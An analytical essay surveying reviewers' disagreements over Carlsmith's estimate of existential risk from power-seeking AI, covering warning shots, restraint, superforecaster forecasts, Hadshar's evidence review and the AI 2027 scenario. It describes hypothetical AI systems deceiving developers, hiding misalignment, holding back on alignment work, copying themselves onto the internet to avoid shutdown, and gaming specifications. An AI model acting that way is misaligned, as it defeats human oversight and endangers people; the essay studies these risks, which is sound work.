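Aschenbrenner also argued that governments could physically restrict computing power. If a misaligned system began causing havoc, he told Open Philanthropy, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips and the military could fire missiles at its data centres. Carlsmith agreed that the need for computing power would make the largest projects easier to track. But he replied that training uses most of that computing power, so a finished system might be a serious threat with only a small share of the world's supply. He added that a government might be protecting the project, or officials might not be sure enough of the danger to act.

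This reply shows a limit to Anonymous 1's comparison. Even if few organisations can train an APS system, more may become able to run one if the finished model is stolen, sold or published. The objection still lowers the risk, but by less if developers can't keep control of their models after training them.

### Rivals who keep each other in check

Aschenbrenner also thought competition offered protection. He argued that people, companies and countries often have bad aims but usually stop each other from getting too powerful. Amazon, for example, is very powerful and not very well aligned with humanity's overall goals, yet society more or less keeps it under control. He expected something similar in a world with many advanced AI systems, where it shouldn't be hard to tell one system to fight another.

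Carlsmith's main reply to Open Philanthropy's reviewer was that rivals can keep each other in check without protecting anyone else. No single human has taken over the world, and human institutions constantly compete, but chimpanzees still have little control over what happens to them. He imagined several powerful AI systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. They might be evenly matched, but if no human institution could compete with any of them, that balance wouldn't help humans.

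He also pointed out that someone who wants a misaligned system to win a fight has a reason to give it more resources, autonomy and capabilities. Deployment pressure would continue after the first bad release, because the obvious defence against one dangerous system would be to give more power to another. Aschenbrenner's argument is a reason to expect less risk if defenders have AI systems they can trust, but without such systems the rivalry he relies on could increase it.

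### Power that people hand over

Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that humans will give AI systems power voluntarily. A company might let an AI system approve its spending because the system makes better decisions than the finance department, and a government might do the same with parts of its budget. The system could gain this power without hacking anything or deceiving anyone, and each decision to hand it over could be sensible for the people who made it.

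In his review, Aschenbrenner suggested that people might gradually hand control to many different AI systems. Carlsmith replied that in the scenarios he had in mind, "a lot of the power would be taken rather than given". For example, a system might copy itself onto the internet, secretly make money, and never be shut down. But in his exchange with Open Philanthropy's reviewer, Carlsmith also allowed that the engineered chimpanzees could gain a lot of power without deceiving anyone, because some people found them too useful or profitable to give up.

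In the review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel asked about a world in which digital copies of human minds come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith answered that it would be an edge case for his definition of disempowerment if AI-like beings took over through voluntary, mutually beneficial trade but most humans, on reflection, wouldn't have wanted the result. He added that such cases could well matter in practice.

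A voluntary handover therefore raises the chance that humans lose control, but it doesn't necessarily raise Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which covers only power that AI systems seek in unintended ways. Not every handover would be a catastrophe, either. Carlsmith accepts that it may eventually be right for humans to give up power intentionally, and Tarsney thought it plausible that in some scenarios where humans are disempowered, they should have empowered the AI systems but didn't.

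Garfinkel wondered whether humans might lose control one small piece at a time, to a different set of AI systems each year. Carlsmith thought this could happen, but was more hopeful that people would notice a slow loss and organise to stop it. He put more weight on a takeover by a subset of AI systems, or on misaligned systems gaining power all over the world in a short period, perhaps less than five years. Levinstein's scenario is most worrying between these extremes, when humans lose control slowly enough that each step looks like an ordinary business decision, but too fast for anyone to reverse earlier steps.

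## The reviewers' dispute over warning shots and restraint

A visible failure might make people stop and take back control before it is too late. The reviewers disagreed widely about whether this would happen. The best numerical measure of their disagreement is the probability each gave premise 4, on trillion-dollar failures, assuming the first three premises. These probabilities ranged from 10% to 95%.

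The table below lists these scores next to those for premise 5, that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity. The last two columns, calculated from both scores, split each premise 4 score into failures from which humanity recovers and failures that end in disempowerment.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Failure, then recovery | Failure, then disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
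| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 24% | 71% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 18% | 72% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 80% | far below 1% | about 80% or more | below 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 52% | 13% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 23% | 40% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 30% | 0.2% |
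| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Soares (off the cuff) | 95% | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 39% | 26% |

Excluding Soares, the median score for premise 4 is 65%, which is again Carlsmith's number. The match is weak support for his estimate, because the median reviewer, Aschenbrenner, told Open Philanthropy that he would accept Carlsmith's figure. If he is excluded too, the median is 71.5%.

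Soares mainly answered the three-premise version of the argument, but he briefly went through all six premises near the end of *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave premise 4 a probability of 95% and premise 2, which concerns incentives, a probability of 100%.

The disagreement over premise 4 affects the total risk more than the disagreement over premise 2. If we put each reviewer's score for premise 4 into Carlsmith's calculation and keep his other numbers, the risk of existential catastrophe ranges from 0.8% to 7.5%.

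### What a high score means

A reviewer could give premise 4 a high probability and still expect things to turn out well. Wallace gave it 95% but put the overall risk at 2%, mostly because he saw a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. Anonymous 2 thought a trillion-dollar failure was likely but permanent disempowerment was extremely unlikely.

Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 are 55 percentage points apart on premise 4, yet their answers imply similar chances of disempowerment, 13% and 9%. Anonymous 1 expected people to get the problem under control before the damage reached a trillion dollars, while Aschenbrenner expected them to do so afterwards. He found damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI.

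Reviewers can give a premise the same probability while expecting very different futures. Soares thought that trillion-dollar failures that didn't kill everyone would be rare. He could still assign 95% to premise 4, because a failure that kills everyone also does more than a trillion dollars of damage.

Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic that started in a laboratory, or a policy that slowed economic growth, and some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was somewhat ambiguous. He added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running a successful economy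 of their own.

The last column of the table comes close to the estimate Garfinkel wanted. Its median, again without Soares, is 20%, compared with Carlsmith's 26%. But premise 4 is still useful for distinguishing reviewers who expect people to act on early warnings from those who expect them to act only after a disaster, because the last column doesn't separate them.

### The case for restraint

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner described the most detailed route to restraint. He expected APS systems to arrive late, in a world already full of very capable but narrower AI. In his scenario, an APS system causes a particularly frightening failure, but people shut it down. A moratorium on APS systems follows, and researchers use the narrower ones to work on alignment in the meantime. Companies might accept this more easily than a ban on all advanced AI, because they could keep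 selling the narrower products.

Aschenbrenner expected such a response mainly because he thought societies were already too cautious about new technology. He pointed out that officials halted the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects, even though a dangerous variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He thought these trials could have made vaccines available at least six months earlier, giving the country that ran them a huge competitive advantage.

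This is a good counterexample to a simple theory of competition, since governments had a lot to gain from moving first and mostly didn't. They held back without a treaty, because officials in different countries were cautious in similar ways. One exception was Russia, which approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trials that normally come first. Carlsmith replied that it was helpful to remember how risk-averse people often are, but that there were examples in the other direction, such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or contagious to study it.

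Aschenbrenner also thought that climate change supported his side. He argued that people tolerate slow and moderate harms, but fought the Nazis when the Nazis threatened to take over the world. He therefore expected people to let an AI system take over only if it was subtly misaligned, and to stop one with terrible objectives. Carlsmith doubted that people's determination would be enough, because in most of the cases that worried him, people would want to stop the process but be unable to.

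Aschenbrenner thought it would be especially hard for many AI systems to deceive people together, because there would be many opportunities for warning shots and for one system to defect. Carlsmith replied that his scenario didn't require a conspiracy, since many systems could be misaligned for the same reason and each might deceive people on its own. He agreed that it would help if one system truthfully exposed another, and that people should try to create incentives for this, but he considered it a temporary fix at best. His reply gives little reason to doubt that warnings would come, since people would have a chance to discover each separate deception. He mainly doubted that the warnings would lead to a lasting solution.

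Anonymous 1, an engineer, was the most optimistic reviewer about premise 4, and expected warning shots and corrective feedback loops to prevent most high-impact failures. Anonymous 1 also suggested that to make AI systems more capable, developers may need better control over how the systems make decisions. If so, a company in a hurry would have to do some of the safety work anyway, so less would depend on its willingness to wait.

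Anonymous 1 still gave premise 5 a probability of 90%. This isn't necessarily inconsistent. If the feedback loops have already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, they are probably weaker than the engineer expected and may fail again.

Anonymous 2 pointed out that warnings could also come from human misuse of AI. If criminals used an AI agent to shut down a chain of hospitals, the agent would be doing what they wanted, so this wouldn't be misaligned power-seeking. But it might lead governments to license powerful models, require better security and monitor large data centres, which would also make it harder for a misaligned system to spread. Misuse can provide this kind of warning early, because a system can be misused without having strategic awareness or objectives of its own.

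However, people might learn the wrong lesson from the hospital attack. If they conclude that the danger is criminals getting hold of AI, they may restrict access to a few trusted companies and pay little attention to whether those companies' systems are aligned.

### The narrow band

Replying to Aschenbrenner's scenario in the Open Philanthropy review, Carlsmith said that a worldwide moratorium would require a great deal of coordination, because AI would be a broad and profitable industry and an important source of power. He added that the failure would have to be frightening enough to bring about the moratorium, but the system would have to be too weak to succeed. He suggested that few levels of capability might meet both conditions.

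Suppose we could score AI systems from 0 to 100. A system that scores 60 can cause a failure that leads to a moratorium, and one that scores 70 can defeat any attempt to stop it. If each generation scores 5 points higher than the last, two generations will fall between these thresholds. If each generation scores 25 points higher, and we don't know where the steps will land, there is only a 40% chance that a generation will fall between them.

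The width of the band depends on people as well as on AI. It is wider if the public is easily alarmed, because a weaker system would then be enough to cause a moratorium, or if people have good defences, because it would then take a stronger system to defeat them. But a system within the band might wait for a better time to act, and so give no warning.

Soares made a stronger version of this argument in his comments on the report. He doubted that many systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He expected small improvements in the quality of an AI system's thinking to produce sudden jumps in what it could do. He thought he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If AI systems improve in the same way, they could pass the dangerous threshold in a weekend.

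Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing, but he questioned whether useful technologies generally appear in such jumps. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. A system that could almost build a very dangerous technology might likewise be able to do something alarming with a cruder version. Still, he sympathized with Soares's point about trillion-dollar failures. He had been considering changing his probability for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might overlap more with worlds where humans lose control.

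If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith's numbers in the table imply a 39% chance of a trillion-dollar failure from which humanity recovers, while Soares's imply about 5%. Carlsmith could still doubt Aschenbrenner's scenario, because the trillion dollars of damage could be spread over many incidents, none of them frightening enough to bring about a moratorium.

Carlsmith accepted that a sufficiently terrible failure would change things. He imagined a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million people. Humans regain control by turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. After that, he could readily imagine research bans, intense international coordination, and countries threatening to bomb any rival that built a big enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that this disaster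 would perhaps be enough, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the system's capabilities would have to fall in a very small range.

So even one of the most pessimistic reviewers thought people might respond to an extreme warning. But the narrow band is a much smaller obstacle to the milder warnings in Carlsmith's report, because comparatively weak systems can produce them.

### Kokotajlo on missing warnings

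Kokotajlo thought that much of other people's optimism depended on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. He had already given some of his reasons in comments on Carlsmith's draft, where he objected that 5% was too low if APS systems might arrive by 2035. In that case he expected few warning shots, and would argue that there would be none, because progress would probably be fast and prominent people would have had little time to start taking the risk seriously.

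Carlsmith expected warnings whether APS systems arrived before or after 2035. He also denied that their early arrival would mean developers could quickly scale them up to systems far better than humans at almost everything. The two men's predictions about warnings therefore depended largely on how fast they expected AI to progress.

Kokotajlo thought people would respond to the warnings that did arrive by patching over the problems, which might delay a disaster but wouldn't prevent it. He also expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, with commentators shouting at each other and misguided people trying to influence governments, and thought it would be hard to find out what was true, let alone choose a sensible policy.

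The reviewer argued that safeguards are easier to design for nuclear weapons than for AI, and that it is much easier to persuade people that a nuclear weapon needs them than to persuade people not to release the newest version of a popular and profitable AI system. Yet he thought the world had been lucky to avoid nuclear war. Carlsmith answered that nuclear weapons, unlike most AI systems, are built to destroy, and that mutually assured destruction creates a danger that many AI releases wouldn't. But he agreed that the history of nuclear weapons, climate change and laboratory accidents ruled out a very low estimate of the chance that people would keep deploying a technology after seeing evidence of catastrophic risk.

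### Soares on clear warnings

Soares expected people to respond badly even to clear warnings. In one of his examples, an AI system draws up plans to kill all humans, and the developers decide to retrain it until it no longer seems to be making such plans. Safety researchers object that this will remove only the visible signs of the problem, but the developers go ahead. In another, the people who recognise the danger have little influence inside the company and can only protest while their colleagues build the system.

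Carlsmith thought the first example underestimated how strongly people would react. If the head of a leading AI company saw a system planning to kill everyone, Carlsmith expected a much more alarmed response than a decision to retrain it. He was less sure how people would react to milder signs, and thought the reaction would also depend on how intense the race was.

In Soares's third example, a system is clearly unsafe to deploy, but a government already has a copy of the code, has deployed it in a risky way, and will probably do something riskier next week. The developers deploy their own copy because they think this is less dangerous than letting the government be the only one to deploy the system. Carlsmith found this easy to imagine. These developers are already convinced that the system is unsafe, so better evidence wouldn't change their decision. They would need some way to stop the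 government's copy.

Soares therefore thought that premise 3 could hold even if a dangerous system did not look very good. People who feel cornered will find reasons to believe it is safe, despite what they can see.

Soares thought this could end in catastrophe even if alignment weren't extraordinarily difficult, as long as it took longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one. Restraint would lengthen that period, but he thought a long enough delay would require worldwide coordination, which he considered our civilisation incapable of.

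Carlsmith expected more time, partly for reasons that didn't depend on people's good judgement. Regulation, bureaucracy and fear of the unfamiliar usually slow the spread of new technologies. He didn't expect a military to put the first advanced AI system it obtained in charge of its nuclear weapons. He also expected years of work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to be informative. Developers would release systems in limited settings, learn what went wrong, and reduce the systems' influence when problems appeared. He thought it was misleading to imagine a single "big red deploy button" that developers would press with almost no data.

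He added that some kinds of incompetence make people safer. The public could overreact to a small accident and slow down AI even if few people understood the real problem, and he mentioned the backlash against nuclear power and self-driving cars. However, such backlash slows AI less when a company can update a product that people already use, without a new factory or a long approval process.

### Two lessons from the pandemic

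Soares's main precedent was also COVID-19, but he and Aschenbrenner drew opposite lessons from it. Soares called the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risks, and bet that governments still wouldn't come close to stopping gain-of-function research worldwide or to building and maintaining the means to develop and deploy vaccines quickly.

He thought gain-of-function research should be an easy case. In his view its benefits are very doubtful and its risks are huge, and only a handful of academics defend it. AI brings visible benefits, and enormous businesses stand to make money from it. If governments can't stop gain-of-function research, he saw no reason to expect them to control AI. He also expected people to explain away an AI failure by claiming that the system made the mistake because it was too stupid.

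Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling. But he thought Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive, because people had reacted so strongly to these much smaller disasters. He didn't expect anyone to respond to a disaster that killed millions by making the system smarter.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, returned to the pandemic and considered two objections: that he might have misunderstood what governments would need to do about AI, and that a government's response depends on the seniority of the officials who recommend sensible policies. If the second objection is right, people could improve the response to a warning by getting such officials into senior positions beforehand.

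Another weakness of the precedent is that people still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so it was an unclear warning about gain-of-function research in particular. An AI failure that investigators could trace to one company's system would be harder to dismiss on those grounds. But governments' failure to prepare for the next pandemic would support Soares's pessimism wherever the virus came from.

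Aschenbrenner and Soares could both be right about the pandemic. A company needed permission to sell a vaccine, so a cautious official could block the sale by doing nothing. Gain-of-function research was already under way, and stopping it worldwide would have required many governments to take new action. In 2021, AI was more like the research than the vaccine, since most releases needed no approval. Cautious officials might therefore do much more to restrain AI if governments set up an approval process before the first serious failure.

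### Separating the disagreements

Nanda thought Carlsmith should have treated warning shots as a separate variable, because the 65% for premise 4 covers futures both with and without them. Some invented numbers show what his proposal would add.

Suppose there is an 80% chance of a clear warning. If one comes, there is still a 60% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and if none comes, the chance is 85%. The overall probability of premise 4 is then

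0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.65,

which matches Carlsmith's figure. If a better response cuts the 60% to 20%, the total falls to 33%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, this would lower the risk of existential catastrophe from about 5.1% to 2.6%.

The benefit is much smaller for someone who shares Kokotajlo's doubts about getting a warning. If the chance of a warning is only 20%, the probability of premise 4 starts at 80%, and the same improvement in the response lowers it only to 72%. Such a person has more reason to look for ways to produce warnings, such as tests that provoke bad behaviour in weaker systems, than to prepare a response to them.

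We can also split the response to a warning into two steps. The important decision-makers have to believe the warning, and then they have to coordinate well enough to hold back. Suppose the chance of a trillion-dollar failure falls to 10% if they do both, and otherwise stays at 85%, as if there had been no warning. The overall chance is then 60%, as in the first calculation, if they do both a third of the time. For example, they might have a two-thirds chance of believing the warning and a one-half chance of coordinating once they believed it.

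The table below shows what happens when we treat some of these steps as certain. The first row gives Carlsmith's totals, but we invented the split behind them.

| Change | Premise 4 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 5.1% |
| A warning always comes | 60% | 4.7% |
| Decision-makers always believe it | 55% | 4.3% |
| Those who believe it always coordinate | 45% | 3.6% |
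| They always believe it and coordinate | 25% | 2.0% |
| A warning always comes, and they always believe it and coordinate | 10% | 0.8% |

Improving coordination has the largest effect of the three single changes only because coordination started with the lowest probability. In general, fixing one step helps little if the others remain weak. To cut the chance of failure after a warning from 60% to 20%, decision-makers would have to both believe the warning and coordinate about 87% of the time. If the two steps were equally likely to succeed, each would have to succeed about 93% of the time.

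Kokotajlo first doubts whether a suitable warning will come. Soares's doubts about trillion-dollar warnings concern the same question. The answer depends largely on how fast AI improves and whether dangerous systems reveal themselves early, so experiments on weaker systems could provide some evidence.

In his example, developers see the warning, retrain the system until its murderous plans disappear, and convince themselves that they have dealt with the problem. Independent investigators might help in this case, especially if they could publish their findings and had no stake in the product.

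Deployment pressure matters most when coordination fails, as in Soares's example of developers who deploy because a government already has their code. Aschenbrenner's vaccine example suggests that many governments may hold back without a formal agreement. But a government that delayed a vaccine didn't have to fear that a rival would use its own vaccine against it. Governments might find it much harder to hold back an AI system when a rival could gain a military advantage from one.

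## How the estimates moved between 2022 and 2025

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report's abstract that raised his estimate of the risk from about 5% to above 10%. He gave no reasons in the note and no new probabilities for the six premises. He doesn't seem to have published revised figures for premises 2 to 4 since. When he compared his views with other forecasters' in October 2023, he still used his 2021 numbers.

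Greater worry about deployment pressure can't account for the whole increase, since even certainty about premises 2 and 4 would have left his total just below 10%. Certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would, on its own, have raised it only to 7.9%. Premise 3 or premise 5 alone could have raised the total to 10%, but its probability would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Smaller increases across premises 1 to 5 would also be enough. For example, probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, respectively, give a total of 10.4%.

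This assumes that he still got his total by multiplying. He may simply have raised the overall figure without going back through each step.

In a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argued that people who expect to feel more worried once they see advanced AI up close should worry more now. By the same reasoning, someone who expects a frightening incident, or "warning shot", and expects to oppose further releases after it already has some reason to oppose them.

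### Twenty-one superforecasters

The largest outside check on Carlsmith's numbers came from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters answered nearly the same questions as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of the superforecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts.

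The superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could revise their forecasts in a final round in May 2023.

The table below compares the median forecasts from both rounds with Carlsmith's original numbers. The last column shows what his 5.1% would become if he adopted the May 2023 figure for that premise and kept his own numbers for the others.

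| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | September 2022 | May 2023 | Carlsmith's total with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.6% |
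| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.2% |
| Direct estimate of the overall risk | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would want APS systems and that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. But they put the chance that a trillion-dollar failure would follow (premise 4) at only a quarter, compared with his estimate of about two thirds. Changing only that figure to theirs would lower his estimate of the total risk to about 2%.

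The superforecasters weren't much more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding a trillion-dollar failure. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives about 10%, compared with his 13.5%, because their higher numbers on the first three premises offset most of the difference on the fourth. They disagreed more about whether humanity would avoid permanent disempowerment after such a failure. Carlsmith put the chance at 60%, and the superforecasters put it at 95%.

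### What the 25% can tell us

A low number for premise 4 could reflect confidence in regulators, in engineers, or in the weakness of the machines.

One of the AI experts gave 100% to both premise 2 and premise 3, but only 0.001% to premise 4. On these numbers, it is certain that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous but tempting ones, yet there is almost no chance of a terrible outcome by 2070. This forecaster must have expected something to prevent that outcome, but declined to make the review public, so we can't tell what it was. At the other extreme, a non-expert gave 100% to both premise 3 and premise 4, and put the overall risk at 12%.

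Only two of the 21 superforecasters gave premise 4 a higher probability than Carlsmith did. In the first round, the AI experts among them gave it a median probability of 13.5%, compared with 40% for the non-experts, even though the experts' median for the incentives premise was slightly higher (89.5% compared with 82%). Each group had about ten people, and individual answers covered almost the whole range, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

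The six medians are also a poor guide to the total risk. Their product fell from 0.9% in September 2022 to 0.2% in May 2023, while the superforecasters' direct estimate of the total risk rose from 0.3% to 1%. The two methods needn't agree, because the group's membership changed and multiplying medians combines answers from different people, but it is odd that their results moved in opposite directions.

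Some individual forecasts had the same problem. One AI expert's six answers multiply to about 0.4%, but that expert put the overall risk at 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but the direct estimate was 5%. Good Judgment had anticipated the multiple stage fallacy and asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from the products of their answers. These two experts' answers fit that fallacy, unless their direct estimates included catastrophes that the premises leave out.

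The medians for each premise are therefore more useful for finding where the disagreement with Carlsmith lies than for calculating the risk. They suggest that people can be sceptical of his conclusion without being sceptical about incentives, as several of the 2021 reviewers were.

In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by then, losing control of it would lead to human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Together these imply a risk of about 2.4%, more than double the 1% they gave for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Some of the difference may come from the later deadline, since people could deploy systems before 2070 and lose control of them afterward.

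The 40% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 80% chance the same group gave to APS systems being feasible by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the two estimates are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but wasn't sure this justified such a large gap.

### Why Carlsmith didn't move far

Carlsmith became slightly less confident after seeing these results. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't changed his mind, and he was unsure how far to defer to estimates without persuasive arguments behind them. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record is less informative about 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

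Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to superforecasters on premise 6. Whether a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and skill at predicting elections or wars may not help much with it. This exception is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to premise 4, because how companies and governments will behave around a dangerous product is much closer to the questions superforecasters usually answer.

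Carlsmith also saw reasons to lower his estimate further. He reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, their lower numbers should make him less so. He noted that financial markets and academic economists also didn't seem to expect the explosive economic growth that he thought advanced AI might bring. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about on paper and might be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, the fact that their written arguments didn't persuade him is only a weak reason to discount their numbers.

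Carlsmith compared his situation to that of the AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was about 2%, while the domain experts' was 12%. He took this as evidence that the disagreement persists after people have engaged with the arguments in some depth. A participant disputed that description in a comment on his post, saying that barely any arguing had happened, at least in their group.

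*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that focused on AI. The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, so this gap exaggerates the difference between typical experts and typical superforecasters.

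### The evidence that Hadshar reviewed

Forecasters could disagree this much partly because there was little direct evidence about several of the premises. Hadshar (2023) assessed the available evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* by reading the relevant research, building a database of examples, and interviewing six AI researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. She didn't interview any sceptics, because she lacked the resources for a representative sample and wanted people who knew the evidence.

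In an appendix, Hadshar matches Carlsmith's premise 3 with her own claims that capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals, and premise 4 with her claim that some of these systems will seek power. Premise 2, on incentives, has no counterpart in her report, and her version of premise 4 omits deployment and the trillion dollars of damage. Her review therefore covers how AI systems might behave, but not whether people would release dangerous ones or what people would do after a warning.

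Hadshar found the strongest evidence for specification gaming, in which a system achieves the goal its designers wrote down but not the one they meant. In a well-known case, OpenAI rewarded an AI agent for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and the agent drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. She found weaker evidence for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. All her examples of it came from demonstrations, and none had caused real-world harm. For power-seeking, there were mathematical proofs and strong conceptual arguments, but as of 2023 she knew of no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world.

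Her few remarks on deployment fit Carlsmith's idea of a superficially attractive system. For specification gaming to cause enormous harm, the flaw would have to be subtle enough for people to use the system where the stakes are high, yet extreme in its effects afterwards. Many flawed systems would be rejected before then. For example, an image classifier that has learned to associate rulers with skin cancer, because doctors often photograph suspicious growths next to a ruler, will perform too badly on more varied pictures to be useful, so nobody is likely to deploy it.

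Hadshar also discusses a flawed system that people deployed, a healthcare screening program in use in 2019. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of patients' care, as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because Black patients have less access to care, less money is spent on them, so the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. It was probably attractive to deploy because it did well on the measure its developers had chosen. But it wasn't seeking power, and its users may not have suspected a problem, so the case doesn't show whether companies will deploy a system when they do suspect one.

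In one experiment in the review, researchers gave AI agents of differing ability the wrong goal. The more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers wanted, sometimes suddenly. If commercial systems behave like this, a company that relies on what it learned from weaker systems could deploy several generations safely and then misjudge the next one.

Hadshar called the overall evidence for existential risk from misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". Her review is directly useful for adjusting the estimate for premise 3, but it is almost no help with premise 2 or with the human choices in premise 4.

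### Aschenbrenner on racing for a lead

Some of the 2021 reviewers later wrote about those human choices at length. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had given only a 25% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), published after he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, he wrote that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

His view of restraint changed along with his timelines. In his review, he expected a frightening failure to lead to a moratorium. In the essays, he argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, because whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability could gain a decisive military advantage. He still took alignment seriously, but he now thought that a comfortable lead would allow time for safety work, because a country well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage.

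If the safety work takes six months, a country with a two-year lead can stop for that long and still be 18 months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead ends up four months behind. On this argument, competition makes deployment dangerous when the race is close, and the remedy is a larger lead.

This only works if the leader is willing to use its lead. A government that has spent years telling its companies and voters that the race is a matter of survival may find it hard to stop, even when it is far ahead. Trying to build a lead may also prompt the other side to speed up or to steal the leader's models. Aschenbrenner recognised the danger of theft and called for much tighter security at AI companies.

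### The choice in *AI 2027*

Two other reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had both thought trillion-dollar failures very likely. They later wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It is a detailed fictional scenario about an American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research.

In the scenario, OpenBrain comes to rely on a system called Agent-4 to design its successor. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Tools for examining its internal workings suggest that it has been thinking about deceiving them, and it seems to be holding back on alignment research. The evidence is worrying but not conclusive. A leaked memo makes the evidence public and causes an outcry. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

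AI 2027 has two endings. In the first, the committee keeps using Agent-4 and approves quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself, people give that successor more and more responsibility because it is so useful, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the second, the committee slows down, restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and confirms that Agent-4 has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The government combines the computing power of several American companies, which helps preserve the country's lead during the delay.

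The first ending closely follows Carlsmith's worries from 2021, including the repair that removes only the symptoms and the rival that makes waiting look dangerous. But the events are invented, so the story isn't evidence that a real committee would behave this way. It is more useful for showing how much has to go right in the second ending. The warning has to come before the system can defeat its developers, someone has to leak it, and the safer method has to work in the time available. If building a safe replacement took three years instead of a few months, the same vote to slow down might only delay the disaster or let the Chinese rival take the lead.

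### Carlsmith on restraint and Anthropic

Carlsmith gave restraint a larger role in his later work. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), he described three things a civilisation needs to develop AI safely: progress on safety techniques, accurate evaluation of how risky a system is, and the ability to hold back when the risk is too high, which he called "capability restraint". In the decision model of his 2021 report, better risk evaluation would correct a developer's estimate of the danger, and capability restraint would let the developer act on that estimate without losing to a rival.

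Carlsmith applied the deployment argument to Anthropic when he explained why he was joining the company despite his concerns. He thought the technology AI companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic wasn't immune to the race dynamics and other incentives that could lead to catastrophe. He also thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept.

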